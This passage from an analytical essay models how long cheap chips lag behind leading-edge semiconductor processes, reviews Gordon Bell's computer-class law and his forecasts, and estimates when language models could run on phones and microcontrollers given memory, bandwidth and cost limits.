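The density gap between leading-edge and cheap chips equals whatever the leading edge gained over the past L years, so after a slowdown the gap takes L years to finish narrowing. Suppose the lag is ten years and the leading edge's doubling time rises from two years to three. Four years later, the past decade contains six years of fast progress, which multiplied density by 8, and four years of slow progress, which multiplied it by 2.5. The gap is then about 20 times. During those four years, cheap chips still double in density every two years,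 because they are reaching densities that the leading edge reached before the slowdown.

If the lag is constant, cheap chips improve at the same rate as leading-edge chips, only later. A long lag alone is therefore no reason to expect slow progress.

A growing lag does slow them down. If the lag lengthens by r years every year, the date that cheap chips are copying moves forward by only 1 − r years each year. Then, counting in doublings per year,

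growth of cheap chips = (1 − r) × growth of the leading edge at the date they are copying

If r is 0.3, the density of cheap chips grows at 70% of the leading edge's earlier rate. If the leading edge doubled every two years, cheap chips double every 2.9 years and gain a factor of 11 over a decade instead of 32. Over the same decade, the lag grows from 10 years to 13, and the gap in density grows from 32 times to about 90.

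A value of 0.3 is realistic for ST's STM32 microcontrollers. Their lag grew by about 0.2 years per year between 2010 and 2024 when measured by node names, and by about 0.4 between 2010 and 2025 when measured by density. Both figures are based on very few chips.

If the leading edge stopped improving, cheap chips could keep getting denser for up to L years, until they caught up. With a ten-year lag and a two-year doubling time, they could still become 32 times denser. They might stop well short of that, because a denser process has to be worth its price, and transistors no longer get much cheaper from one node to the next.

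Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, was more optimistic. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Bell (1997) wrote, "Even if Moore's Law ends tomorrow, we can coast for decades." He thought engineers would need decades to invent all the products made possible by existing densities and those expected soon. This reason has little to do with the lag, but new uses for cheap chips could indeed keep appearing after their density stops rising.

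### What the model leaves out

The model predicts density, but most questions about cheap devices are about price. A ten-cent chip might have 5 cents of silicon and 5 cents of packaging and testing. If density doubles three times while wafer prices and the other costs stay the same, the silicon cost falls by 88%, to 0.6 cents. The whole chip still costs 5.6 cents, only 44% less, and higher density alone cannot bring it below 5 cents.

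Manufacturers can lower this floor a little. Friday and colleagues found a child's toy whose chip was mounted directly on the circuit board under a blob of black resin. This avoids paying for a separate package, but the chip still has to be tested, attached and covered.

Complete computers have the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) put the growth of circuit density at 60% a year, or about a hundredfold in a decade. But they found that the price of a complete system typically fell only 20% a year, or roughly tenfold in a decade, because packaging and distribution had fixed costs.

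Makers can also use higher density to improve a product while keeping its price the same. In a draft of *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, Bell (2007) asked why people couldn't buy the same computer three years later for a quarter of the price, using chips a quarter of the size. He answered that photos, music and databases needed more memory and speed, and that software grows to fill whatever hardware it runs on. A toothbrush controller faces much less pressure to add memory and speed.

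Some classes of chip stop moving to newer nodes. Their lag then grows by a year every year, so a forecast that assumes a constant lag becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. These classes can also start moving again after a long pause. TSMC describes a 90 nm process as the successor to its 180 nm one for chips such as those in chargers and audio amplifiers. It began volume production with this version of 90 nm in 2024, 21 years after the first 90 nm chips. A forecaster in 2020 could easily have concluded that these products would stay at 180 nm permanently.

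Finally, the lag depends on demand. Zeng (2026) of IDC expected global 200 mm wafer capacity to shrink by about 3% in 2026. A shortage of these older wafers could shorten the lag by giving customers a reason to move to newer nodes, but expensive wafers at the next node would lengthen it. In phones, demand may bring fairly new nodes into cheap products quickly. Counterpoint Research expects processors for entry-level 5G phones to move from 7 and 6 nm to 5 and 4 nm, and those for 4G phones to jump from mature nodes to 7 and 6 nm.

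### Bell's law

The lag model forecasts cheap computing from manufacturing processes, whereas Bell started from prices. He proposed his theory in 1975, when he ran research and development at the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment.

*Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008) defines a computer class as a set of computers in one price range that share a programming environment, a network and a way of interacting with people or other systems. Progress in semiconductors moves computers along three paths.

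On the first path, the price stays about the same and performance rises. For example, an office buys a new PC every few years for about what it paid last time and gets a faster machine. The second path leads to the largest computer that anyone will pay for. Since the mid-1990s, supercomputer builders have followed it by connecting increasing numbers of ordinary microprocessors. The third path leads to new, cheaper classes of computer, which Bell called minimal computers and which appear about once a decade.

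Bell and Gray's 1997 version differed slightly in that it had no separate path for supercomputers. Its third path was the spread of single-chip computers into appliances and other objects. Bell and Gray expected thousands of these, at "essentially zero cost", in things like light switches, motors and walls. The chip in a disposable vape fits that description well.

The decade comes from the 20% yearly fall in price. After ten years, a computer with a given function costs 0.8¹⁰, or about a tenth, of what it did. Bell thought a tenfold reduction was enough to bring in new buyers, new uses and new manufacturers. The table gives Bell's sequence from *Industry's evolutionary path*, a set of slides from about 2005.

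| Decade | Typical price | New class |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Millions of dollars | Mainframes |
| 1970s | $10,000 to $100,000 | Minicomputers |
| 1980s | $10,000 | Workstations and PCs |
| 1990s | $1,000 | PCs |
| 2000s | Hundreds of dollars | Handheld organisers and mobile phones |
| 2010s | $10 | Wireless sensors |

The pattern is less regular than it looks. PCs appear twice, and in 1997 Bell and Gray put the price of 1980s PCs at $2,000 and of 1980s workstations at $20,000. They also allowed 10 to 15 years between classes. With that much freedom in choosing the classes, prices and dates, it would be hard to find a decade that contradicts the law outright.

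Bell's minimal computers don't need the newest process. By his count, a simple Arm processor core used fewer than 100,000 transistors when the largest Intel processors had more than a billion. Such a core takes up only a corner of a cheap chip made on an old node, leaving room for memory, sensors or a radio. A new class of computer can therefore appear without any change in the lag. The One Laptop Per Child project, which Bell described as a possible new minimal PC, saved money mostly in other ways, by replacing the hard disk with 1 GB of flash and using a smaller screen and less memory. The project aimed for $100, but the laptop cost $188 in late 2007, about half the price of the cheapest ordinary PCs.

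Older classes of computers disappear when cheaper ones take over their work. Cheap computers sell in larger numbers, which pays for faster improvement, and several can work together. According to Bell, machines with multiple microprocessors displaced minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995. He also estimated that manufacturing costs fall by 10 to 15% each time the total number of units ever made doubles. That effect is too weak to produce a new class by itself, because even at 15%, a tenfold fall in cost takes about 14 doublings, which would raise the total number of units made more than 16,000-fold.

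Bell's ten-year interval depends on how fast prices fall. If prices fall by a fraction p each year, a tenfold reduction takes

years = ln(10) / −ln(1 − p)

A tenfold fall in price takes about 10 years at 20% a year, 22 years at 10% and 45 years at 5%. If costs fall more slowly after 28 nm, new classes of computer should appear less often. There may also be little room for cheaper classes. The lowest of the nine price tiers in Bell's slides was $1, for things like musical greeting cards. A ten-cent microcontroller is already below that, though it still needs a circuit board and a power source to be useful.

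*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) proposes sorting the classes by power consumption instead of price. This would suit battery-powered devices, which can keep benefiting from newer chips even when the chips don't get cheaper.

### How Bell's forecasts turned out

In 1975, Bell forecast that a shared computer with 8 MB of memory, which then cost $1 million, would sell for $8,000 in 1997. That is a fall of 19.7% a year for 22 years, so the forecast was essentially his 20% rule applied to one machine. Bell and Gray reported in 1997 that it had been accurate. Bell was assessing his own forecast, but he and Gray also admitted he had missed that mass production would push prices lower still and lead to sales of 100 million PCs a year.

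Bell made several forecasts in his 2008 article that outsiders can check. He called clusters with up to a million processors "likely" by 2010. TOP500's *No. 1 system in June 2012* identifies IBM's Sequoia, with 1,572,864 cores, as the first supercomputer with more than a million. If each core counts as a processor, Bell's forecast was about two years early.

*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* credits Bell with predicting that supercomputers would combine many computers after 2000, but he had changed his mind by 1997. That year, he and Gray thought clusters were unlikely to be useful for scientific computing because the machines would have to exchange too much data. They expected scientists to stay with specialised machines whose processors shared one memory. Bell's 2008 article describes clusters replacing those machines from the mid-1990s, so that shift had begun before the 1997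 forecast.

Bell also predicted in the 2008 article that phone-sized devices would become the world's personal computer around 2010. According to figures from the research firm Canalys, reported in Engadget's *Canalys* (2012), manufacturers shipped 487.7 million smartphones and 414.6 million PCs, including tablets, in 2011. The growth rates in the same figures imply that PCs were still ahead in 2010, at about 361 million to 300 million. By this measure Bell was right to within a year, although he was predicting only two or three years ahead and smartphones were already on sale.

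Bell was much too optimistic about sensors. His slides listed $10 wireless sensors as the new computer class of the 2010s, and in the 2008 article he expected tens of billions of dust-sized wireless devices to arrive "rapidly", and eventually a trillion. IoT Analytics (2026) counted 21.1 billion connected devices of all kinds at the end of 2025, few of which can be close to the size of dust. At the current growth of 13% a year, the count would reach a trillion around 2057. Bell gave no date for the trillion, so that prediction can't strictly be wrong. He also counted radio identification tags, so the comparable total would be higher if IoT Analytics leaves them out.

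The forecast most relevant to microcontrollers was the least accurate. In 1997, Bell and Gray expected a PC on one chip by 2002, with at least 32 MB of memory and built-in speech recognition. Bell's slides from a few years after that deadline list 384 KB of RAM for Microsoft's SPOT smart watches, about 1% of the forecast. ST's STM32N6 microcontroller of 2024 has 4.2 MB, about an eighth of the forecast. Cheap computers with far more than 32 MB did become common, but they keep that memory on separate chips, which store data more cheaply.

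Bell and Gray had noticed that Bell's hardware forecasts tended to be too cautious and his software forecasts too hopeful. In 1960, for example, he expected useful speech recognition to take 20 years, and it took almost twice as long. But the forecast of a 32 MB chip was too hopeful, even though it was about hardware. The mistake seems to have been assuming that the high density of memory chips would soon be available on the same die as a cheap processor.

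### An industry forecast of node use

Forecasts of each node's revenue are harder to find than forecasts of computer prices, but one from August 2015 has now reached its target year. *Semiconductor Industry from 2015 to 2025* projected the 2025 foundry market by node. It is by Handel Jones, head of IBS, the consultancy behind the widely quoted design-cost estimates. (He is not the Jones who criticised CSET's wafer prices.)

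The outcomes in the table come from three sources. Gartner (2026) gives preliminary revenue for all semiconductors. Focus Taiwan reports TrendForce's estimate that TSMC's foundry revenue was $122.54 billion, or 69.9% of the market, which implies a foundry market of about $175 billion. The split by node is a rough calculation that divides TSMC's revenue using the shares listed by Stock Analysis and counts all of Samsung's foundry revenue as advanced and all other foundries' revenue as mature.

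| 2025 revenue | Forecast in 2015 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All semiconductors | $656 billion | $793 billion |
| Foundries | $98 billion | about $175 billion |
| Foundries, 16/14 nm and newer | $48 billion | about $112 billion |
| Foundries, older nodes | $49 billion | about $63 billion |

The forecast for older nodes was about 22% below the outcome, while the forecast for advanced nodes was less than half the outcome. The split by node could be off by several billion dollars, because some smaller foundries make 14 nm chips and TSMC combines its small remaining 20 nm business with 16 nm in its reports. Correcting for that wouldn't eliminate the difference between the two errors.

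AI accounts for much of the forecast error. According to Gartner, AI chips made up nearly a third of semiconductor revenue in 2025. Without them, the market would have been about $530 billion, less than Handel Jones expected. He had also argued that foundries couldn't keep growing faster than the chip industry as a whole because their customers' profit margins would shrink. He noted at the time that several foundries disagreed, and they were right.

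Handel Jones didn't expect phone makers to use 5 nm widely by 2025 unless wafers became much cheaper. Wafers at 5 nm stayed expensive, yet Counterpoint Research (2026) found that processors at 5 nm and below made up more than half of smartphone processor shipments in 2025. AI doesn't explain his mistake. Phone makers evidently valued the extra speed and lower power use enough to pay for them. Cost per transistor alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting that a class of products will stop moving to newer process nodes.

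He also wrongly expected two or three fabs to be using 450 mm wafers by 2022 or 2023, and little new capacity to be added at 16/14 nm and older nodes after 2020. But he correctly expected 28 nm to remain a large business, helped by low-power versions for connected devices. In 2025, 28 nm still brought TSMC as much revenue as 16 and 20 nm combined.

### Testing the lag on past dates

Forecasting when a class of chips will first use a node takes much less information than forecasting revenue. The simplest rule is that each class will reach the next node after the same lag as last time. The table applies this rule to the first-use dates for cheap phones, Raspberry Pi computers and STM32 microcontrollers. For example, the STM32 family reached 90 nm with a lag of seven years. Chips at 45/40 nm first went into production in 2007, so the rule predicts a 40 nm STM32 in 2014.

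| Class | Node | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones under $200 | 16/14 nm | 2017 | 2016 | 1 year early |
| Phones under $200 | 7 nm | 2020 | 2020 | none |
| Phones under $200 | 5/4 nm | 2022 | 2023 | 1 year late |
| Phones under $200 | 3 nm | 2025 | after 2025 | at least 1 year late |
| Raspberry Pi | 28 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years late |
| Raspberry Pi | 16 nm | 2023 | 2023 | none |
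| STM32 | 40 nm | 2014 | 2016 | 2 years late |
| STM32 | 16 nm | 2023 | 2024 | 1 year late |

In the seven cases with a known date, the chips arrived an average of one year later than predicted, and four years later at worst. Most of the errors were late arrivals, as expected if lags are growing.

The test overstates the rule's accuracy because it includes only nodes that each class eventually used. For example, the rule would have predicted a 28 nm STM32 in 2019, but ST went straight from 40 nm to 16 nm. The test also excludes ten-cent microcontrollers because the only first-use date for them is uncertain.

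### A forecasting procedure

The following steps use the STM32 family and the 7 nm generation as an example.

1. **Define the event.** "Cheap chips reach 7 nm" could mean many things. "ST sells an STM32 made at 7 nm or newer" is something that people can later check. The words "or newer" allow for skipped nodes.

2. **Measure the latest lag and how fast it is growing.** The same milestone should mark both ends. The STM32 reached 16 nm in 2024 with a lag of ten years, and the lag has been growing by 0.2 to 0.4 years per year.

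3. **Calculate a date.** If the new node entered production in year s, and the class had a lag of L₀ in year t₀ that grows by r a year, the expected date is

   t = t₀ + (s + L₀ − t₀) / (1 − r)

For 7 nm, s is 2018, so the formula gives 2028 if the lag is constant, 2029 if r is 0.2 and about 2031 if r is 0.4.

4. **Check that the process suits the product.** TSMC says that makers of wearable devices have adopted N6e, its low-power process in the 7 nm family, so leakage is probably manageable. Permanent memory is less certain. At 16 nm, it came about ten years after the transistors. The same delay would put it at 2028 for 7 nm, and ST could launch a chip without it sooner, as it did at 16 nm.

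5. **Work out the price separately.** The formula for the cost per chip gives this, using the wafer prices expected for that year. The newer version may well cost more.

6. **Widen the range.** Past errors of up to four years suggest a range of about 2028 to 2035 for the example. A separate probability should cover the chance that the move doesn't happen at all. With the cost per transistor no longer falling, one in three seems reasonable for a 7 nm STM32, but that number is a judgement and nothing in the data fixes it.

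The result is a date for the first chip, which will probably be expensive. The typical microcontroller uses a process 15 to 20 years old, so 7 nm would become typical between 2033 and 2038 at the earliest, and only if makers of ordinary microcontrollers find it worth the cost.

It is very uncertain when ten-cent chips will first reach 14 nm. The date would be 2034 with a constant 20-year lag, or about 2039 if the lag has been growing by 0.3 years per year since 2023. Both dates assume that such chips will go past 28 nm, and many probably won't, given the economics of small dies. It is safer to forecast that they will reach 40 or 28 nm by the mid-2030s, because transistors keep getting cheaper down to 28 nm.

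The length of the lag also limits how far ahead the procedure can forecast. The newest node in production is 2 nm, from 2025, so a constant ten-year lag allows forecasts for microcontrollers until about 2035, while a three-year lag allows them for cheap phones only until 2028. Beyond those dates, a forecaster has to predict the leading edge too. Laboratory demonstrations can help with this. Handel Jones thought that a new kind of transistor could take ten years to get from first demonstration to high-volume products, and Bell cites a similar rule of 11 years from the chip designer Carver Mead. But many demonstrations never become products, so they are a much weaker guide than a process that a foundry already sells.

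## Does the chip lag decide when AI models run on cheap devices?

Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, run on gaming PCs and some phones, and better software has contributed more to this than newer chips. But ten-cent microcontrollers have so little memory that even a much newer manufacturing process wouldn't make room for a useful chatbot at that price.

### A gaming card less than a year behind

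In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, compared the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card with the best models anywhere. On average, the models on the card were 6 to 12 months behind. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500.

Epoch considered only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns during training, and they have to fit in the card's memory:

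memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead

Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but users can round it to about 4 bits with a small loss of quality. Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter. The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far. Epoch assumed the cache takes 6.6 GB for about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and other software takes 2 GB. The RTX 5090 has just under 30 GB in these units, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters.

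Long answers lower that limit. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some average 20,000 tokens. The cache then takes 15 GB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

For each of four measures, Epoch fitted one trend line to the best models that fit on a gaming card and another to the best models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

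| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several tests combined, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

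Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits this, since developers can't easily prepare a model for whatever users ask. The lag for an even smaller model in Epoch's data, Tencent's four-billion-parameter Hunyuan 4B, depends on the test. In August 2025, the model scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, which the best models had reached about 11 months earlier. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which the best models had passed by February 2024, at least 17 months earlier. Part of the difference may come from how each tester ran the model.

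The small models' faster progress on LM Arena probably can't last, because developers can use the same techniques to improve large models. The small models were gaining 125 points a year and the best models 80. The gap in summer 2025 was about 80 points, so at those rates a gaming PC would be running the best model in the world by about the middle of 2027, which is very unlikely.

A lag in process nodes does not explain this delay. The RTX 5090's processor is made on a 5 nm-class TSMC process, as are Nvidia's data-centre processors of the same generation, and only one newer node was in volume production when the card went on sale in January 2025. The previous card, the RTX 4090, used the same class of process and could hold a model of about 28 billion parameters. The limit rose to 40 billion because Nvidia gave the RTX 5090 32 GB of memory, up from 24 GB.

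It also doesn't measure what cheap devices can do. The card costs $2,500, as much as a dozen $200 phones, and the rest of the computer costs extra. Yet Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes open models that run on a personal computer as "accessible for billions of people".

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. Many of these open models are far too big for a gaming card. DeepSeek V3, an older open model with 671 billion parameters, needs 336 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, according to CodeSOTA (2026).

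The outlook for a single card may be a little worse than in 2025. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models at the time, the card would be about 22 months behind them, nearly twice the longest lag Epoch reported.

### Why the same AI gets cheaper

A model of a given ability can become cheaper to run because chips improve, algorithms improve, or companies cut their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these causes. It uses prices collected from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on a whole test, multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token. Price per token alone can be misleading because newer models often cost less per token but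 use many more tokens.

They then fitted the equation

log(price of test) = a + b × ln(Y / (1 − Y)) + c × t

where Y is the share of questions the model gets right and t is time in years. If c is negative, the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7 a year, but it was based on only 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

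To separate out the effect of competition on prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the science test and 4.7 on the mathematics test. Dividing these factors by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves the part due to algorithms. The table gives the yearly factors, which multiply to the total apart from rounding.

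| Cause | Science test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On both tests, algorithms account for the largest share. The hardware factor is based on a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of computing. But the title of the source cited for that figure gives a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, which lowers the cost by only 23%. Using 23% would lower the hardware factor to 1.3 and raise the algorithm factor to about 3.5.

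"Algorithms" here includes distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. The large model might write out solutions to hundreds of thousands of problems, which the small one learns to imitate. In Epoch's consumer-card data, Qwen2.5 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of the model trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, and this version scored 62%. Both versions need the same amount of memory for their parameters, so the higher score didn't require a better chip. However, the distilled version takes longer to answer because it writes out long reasoning.

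Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate a faster fall, of 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives a higher figure still, a fall of roughly 30-fold over the year to August 2026.

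Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing gets about 35% cheaper a year, close to the hardware figure Gundlach and colleagues use. Better chips would then explain only about a sixth of the fall in the price of AI.

Some of the rest of the price fall may be temporary. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall came from AI companies using investors' money to sell at a loss. Such subsidies are less likely to distort the open-weight results because many unrelated companies sell access to the same models, though some of them may be subsidising their customers too.

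For cheap devices, the average rate matters less than the rate for older, weaker models. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. On GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost falls 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model has been rising by 3 to 18 times a year, depending on the test. Each level of ability gets cheaper after a model first reaches it, but the newest levels start out more expensive. The models that run on a cheap device can therefore keep improving and still fall further behind the best ones.

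### Memory sets the limit

A model with one billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 0.5 GB. That is 500 times the 1 MB of RAM in a large microcontroller such as ST's STM32H7, and about 160,000 times the RAM in the disposable vape. The table shows the largest model whose parameters would fit in each device at about 4 bits per parameter, ignoring the program that runs the model.

| Device | Memory available for parameters | Largest model |
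|---|---|---|
| Chip in the disposable vape | 24 KB of flash | 48,000 parameters |
| STM32N6 microcontroller | 4.2 MB of RAM | 8 million |
| Phone with 2 GB to spare | 2 GB of RAM | 4 billion |
| RTX 5090 | about 21 GB after cache and overhead | 40 billion |

The device also has to read the parameters quickly enough. To write one token, an ordinary language model uses nearly every parameter, so

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of model

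where bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. A phone that reads 50 GB a second can write at most 25 tokens a second with a 2 GB model. A cheaper phone with 15 GB a second would manage 7.5, which is still about as fast as people read. But a reasoning model that needs 20,000 tokens for a hard question would take 13 minutes on the first phone and 44 minutes on the second. Two models with the same test score can therefore be very different to use.

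A faster processor doesn't help much when memory is the bottleneck. The STM32N6 has a neural-network accelerator that ST rates at 600 billion operations a second. A one-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the accelerator could in principle produce 300 tokens a second. But the model is more than 100 times larger than the chip's RAM. The chip could read it from separate flash memory, but at an assumed 200 MB a second, each token would take 2.5 seconds and a 100-token answer would take over four minutes.

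Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses roughly three billion at a time, so it writes about as fast as a three-billion-parameter model. All 30 billion still have to be in memory, so the technique doesn't help a device that is short of memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that ordinary models still gave the best value at the lowest levels of accuracy. They suspect that each "expert" has to be above a certain size to be useful.

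Reading memory also takes energy. If each bit takes 5 picojoules, an assumed but plausible figure for phone memory, reading a 2 GB model once takes 0.08 joules. At 25 tokens a second, with one read per token, that is 2 watts, excluding arithmetic. A phone has no fan and can shed only a few watts of heat for long, so doubling the memory bandwidth wouldn't necessarily double the model's speed. Memory reads for a 20,000-token answer would use 1,600 joules, about 2% of a typical phone battery.

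### What phones and microcontrollers run

Phone makers have chosen models of about the size this arithmetic suggests. Google's first Gemini Nano models, from 2023, had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google distilled them from larger models and stored them at 4 bits per parameter. Apple's 2025 model for iPhones had about three billion parameters at 2 bits each, or 0.75 GB. It needed at least an iPhone 15 Pro, which has 8 GB of RAM.

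The models keep improving at roughly the same size. Google's Gemma 4 E4B is a free model that runs on a phone. According to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, it matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model 23 months earlier, on a set of short programming exercises called HumanEval. Small models can do well on such a narrow test without matching larger ones on other tasks. Tunguz also calculates that the number of parameters needed for that score fell 450-fold, but this figure depends on a guess because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size.

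The 23-month delay has little to do with the two or three years that new nodes take to reach phones under $200, although the two periods are close in length. Running a model of this size takes about 2 GB of free RAM, and a phone with 4 GB needs much of its memory for the operating system and other apps. A cheap phone with a 4 nm processor and 4 GB of RAM is therefore worse for running such a model than an older one with a 7 nm processor and 8 GB. Because of the memory chip shortage, makers of cheap phones are more likely to cut RAM than add it.

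Microcontrollers run much smaller neural networks that each do one job. MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for such chips, began in 2021 with four:

| Task | Size of network | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise ten spoken words | 52.5 KB | 90% |
| Detect whether a person is in a picture | 325 KB | 80% |
| Sort small pictures into ten categories | 96 KB | 85% |
| Notice unusual sounds from a machine | 270 KB | 0.85 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 |

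Any of these would fit in the STM32H7's 1 MB of RAM, but even the smallest is more than twice the size of the vape's flash.

Tiny networks can also write simple, coherent children's stories. In *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li of Microsoft trained language models with fewer than ten million parameters to do this. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller ones would fit in the RAM of an STM32N6. The models can be this small because the stories use only words that a young child would know, but they can't answer general questions.

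### Does software make the chip lag irrelevant?

The case for ignoring the chip lag is that algorithms improve so much faster than hardware. If hardware gets h times better each year for the same money and algorithms get s times better, then algorithms make up for a chip lag of L years in

years of software progress = L × ln(h) / ln(s)

Gundlach and colleagues' results give h = 1.43 and s = 3.2. At those values, less than four months of software progress makes up for each year of chip lag. A cheap phone with a three-year lag would be only 11 months behind an expensive one, and even a ten-year lag would put it only about three years behind.

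This depends on algorithms for weak models improving as fast as algorithms in general. In the lowest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, the price fell only 1.7-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.2 after dividing out hardware gains. Each year of chip lag would then take two years of software progress to make up. Roodman and Bye's figure of 4.7-fold for two-year-old levels leaves a factor of 3.3, close to the general rate. I put more weight on their figure because GPQA-Diamond is a poor test of weak models. It has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

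But both figures are for prices in data centres, which have plenty of memory. Cheap devices have little, so the model has to shrink to run on them. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. Together, these suggest that a model of a given capability could shrink by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year.

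At that rate, software alone would close a 500-fold gap in about seven years. If the microcontroller's memory also doubled every two years, the gap would close in about five. On this reasoning, the successor to a microcontroller with 1 MB today could, in the early 2030s, run a model as capable as a current one-billion-parameter model.

I doubt the trend can go that far. If memory doubled every two years for five years, the 1 MB chip would have about 6 MB, or 48 million bits. A model that stored ten million facts would have fewer than five bits for each, even if it used none for grammar or reasoning. Compression can exploit patterns among the facts, but the model must still store whatever those patterns don't predict. A small model could look facts up in a separate flash chip, but that chip costs extra and takes time to search. Models for narrow jobs, such as following spoken instructions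 for a washing machine, don't have this problem and could shrink much further.

Even with no node lag, ten-cent chips couldn't hold a one-billion-parameter model in their own RAM. On TSMC's 5 nm process, a RAM cell for one bit takes up about 0.021 square micrometres, so the model's 0.5 GB would need at least 84 square millimetres. At the estimated $8,300 to $17,000 per 5 nm wafer, the silicon for the memory cells alone would cost $10 to $20. Separate DRAM is much denser, but half a gigabyte cost several times as much as a ten-cent chip even before the shortage.

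A connection to a server is often cheaper than more memory. At Roodman and Bye's 0.04 cents a question, a talking toy could answer 1,000 difficult science questions over its life for 40 cents. The toy would need a radio and a working internet connection, and its maker would have to keep paying for the service. Parents may not want recordings of their children to leave the house. But for many products the server is good enough, which weakens the incentive to build cheap chips that can run large models.

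The chip lag matters most for jobs that are only slightly too big for the cheapest chips. Recognising ten spoken words takes 52.5 KB to store the network and roughly 16 KB of RAM to run it. The vape's chip has 24 KB of flash and 3 KB of RAM, so doubling both kinds of memory three times would be enough. If that chip is made at around 90 nm, like its rival, moving to 28 nm would allow about three doublings in the same area of silicon, though flash may shrink less. Ten-cent chips might reach 28 nm by the mid-2030s. A manufacturer that wants voice control sooner can already buy a larger microcontroller, or train a network to recognise only one or two words.
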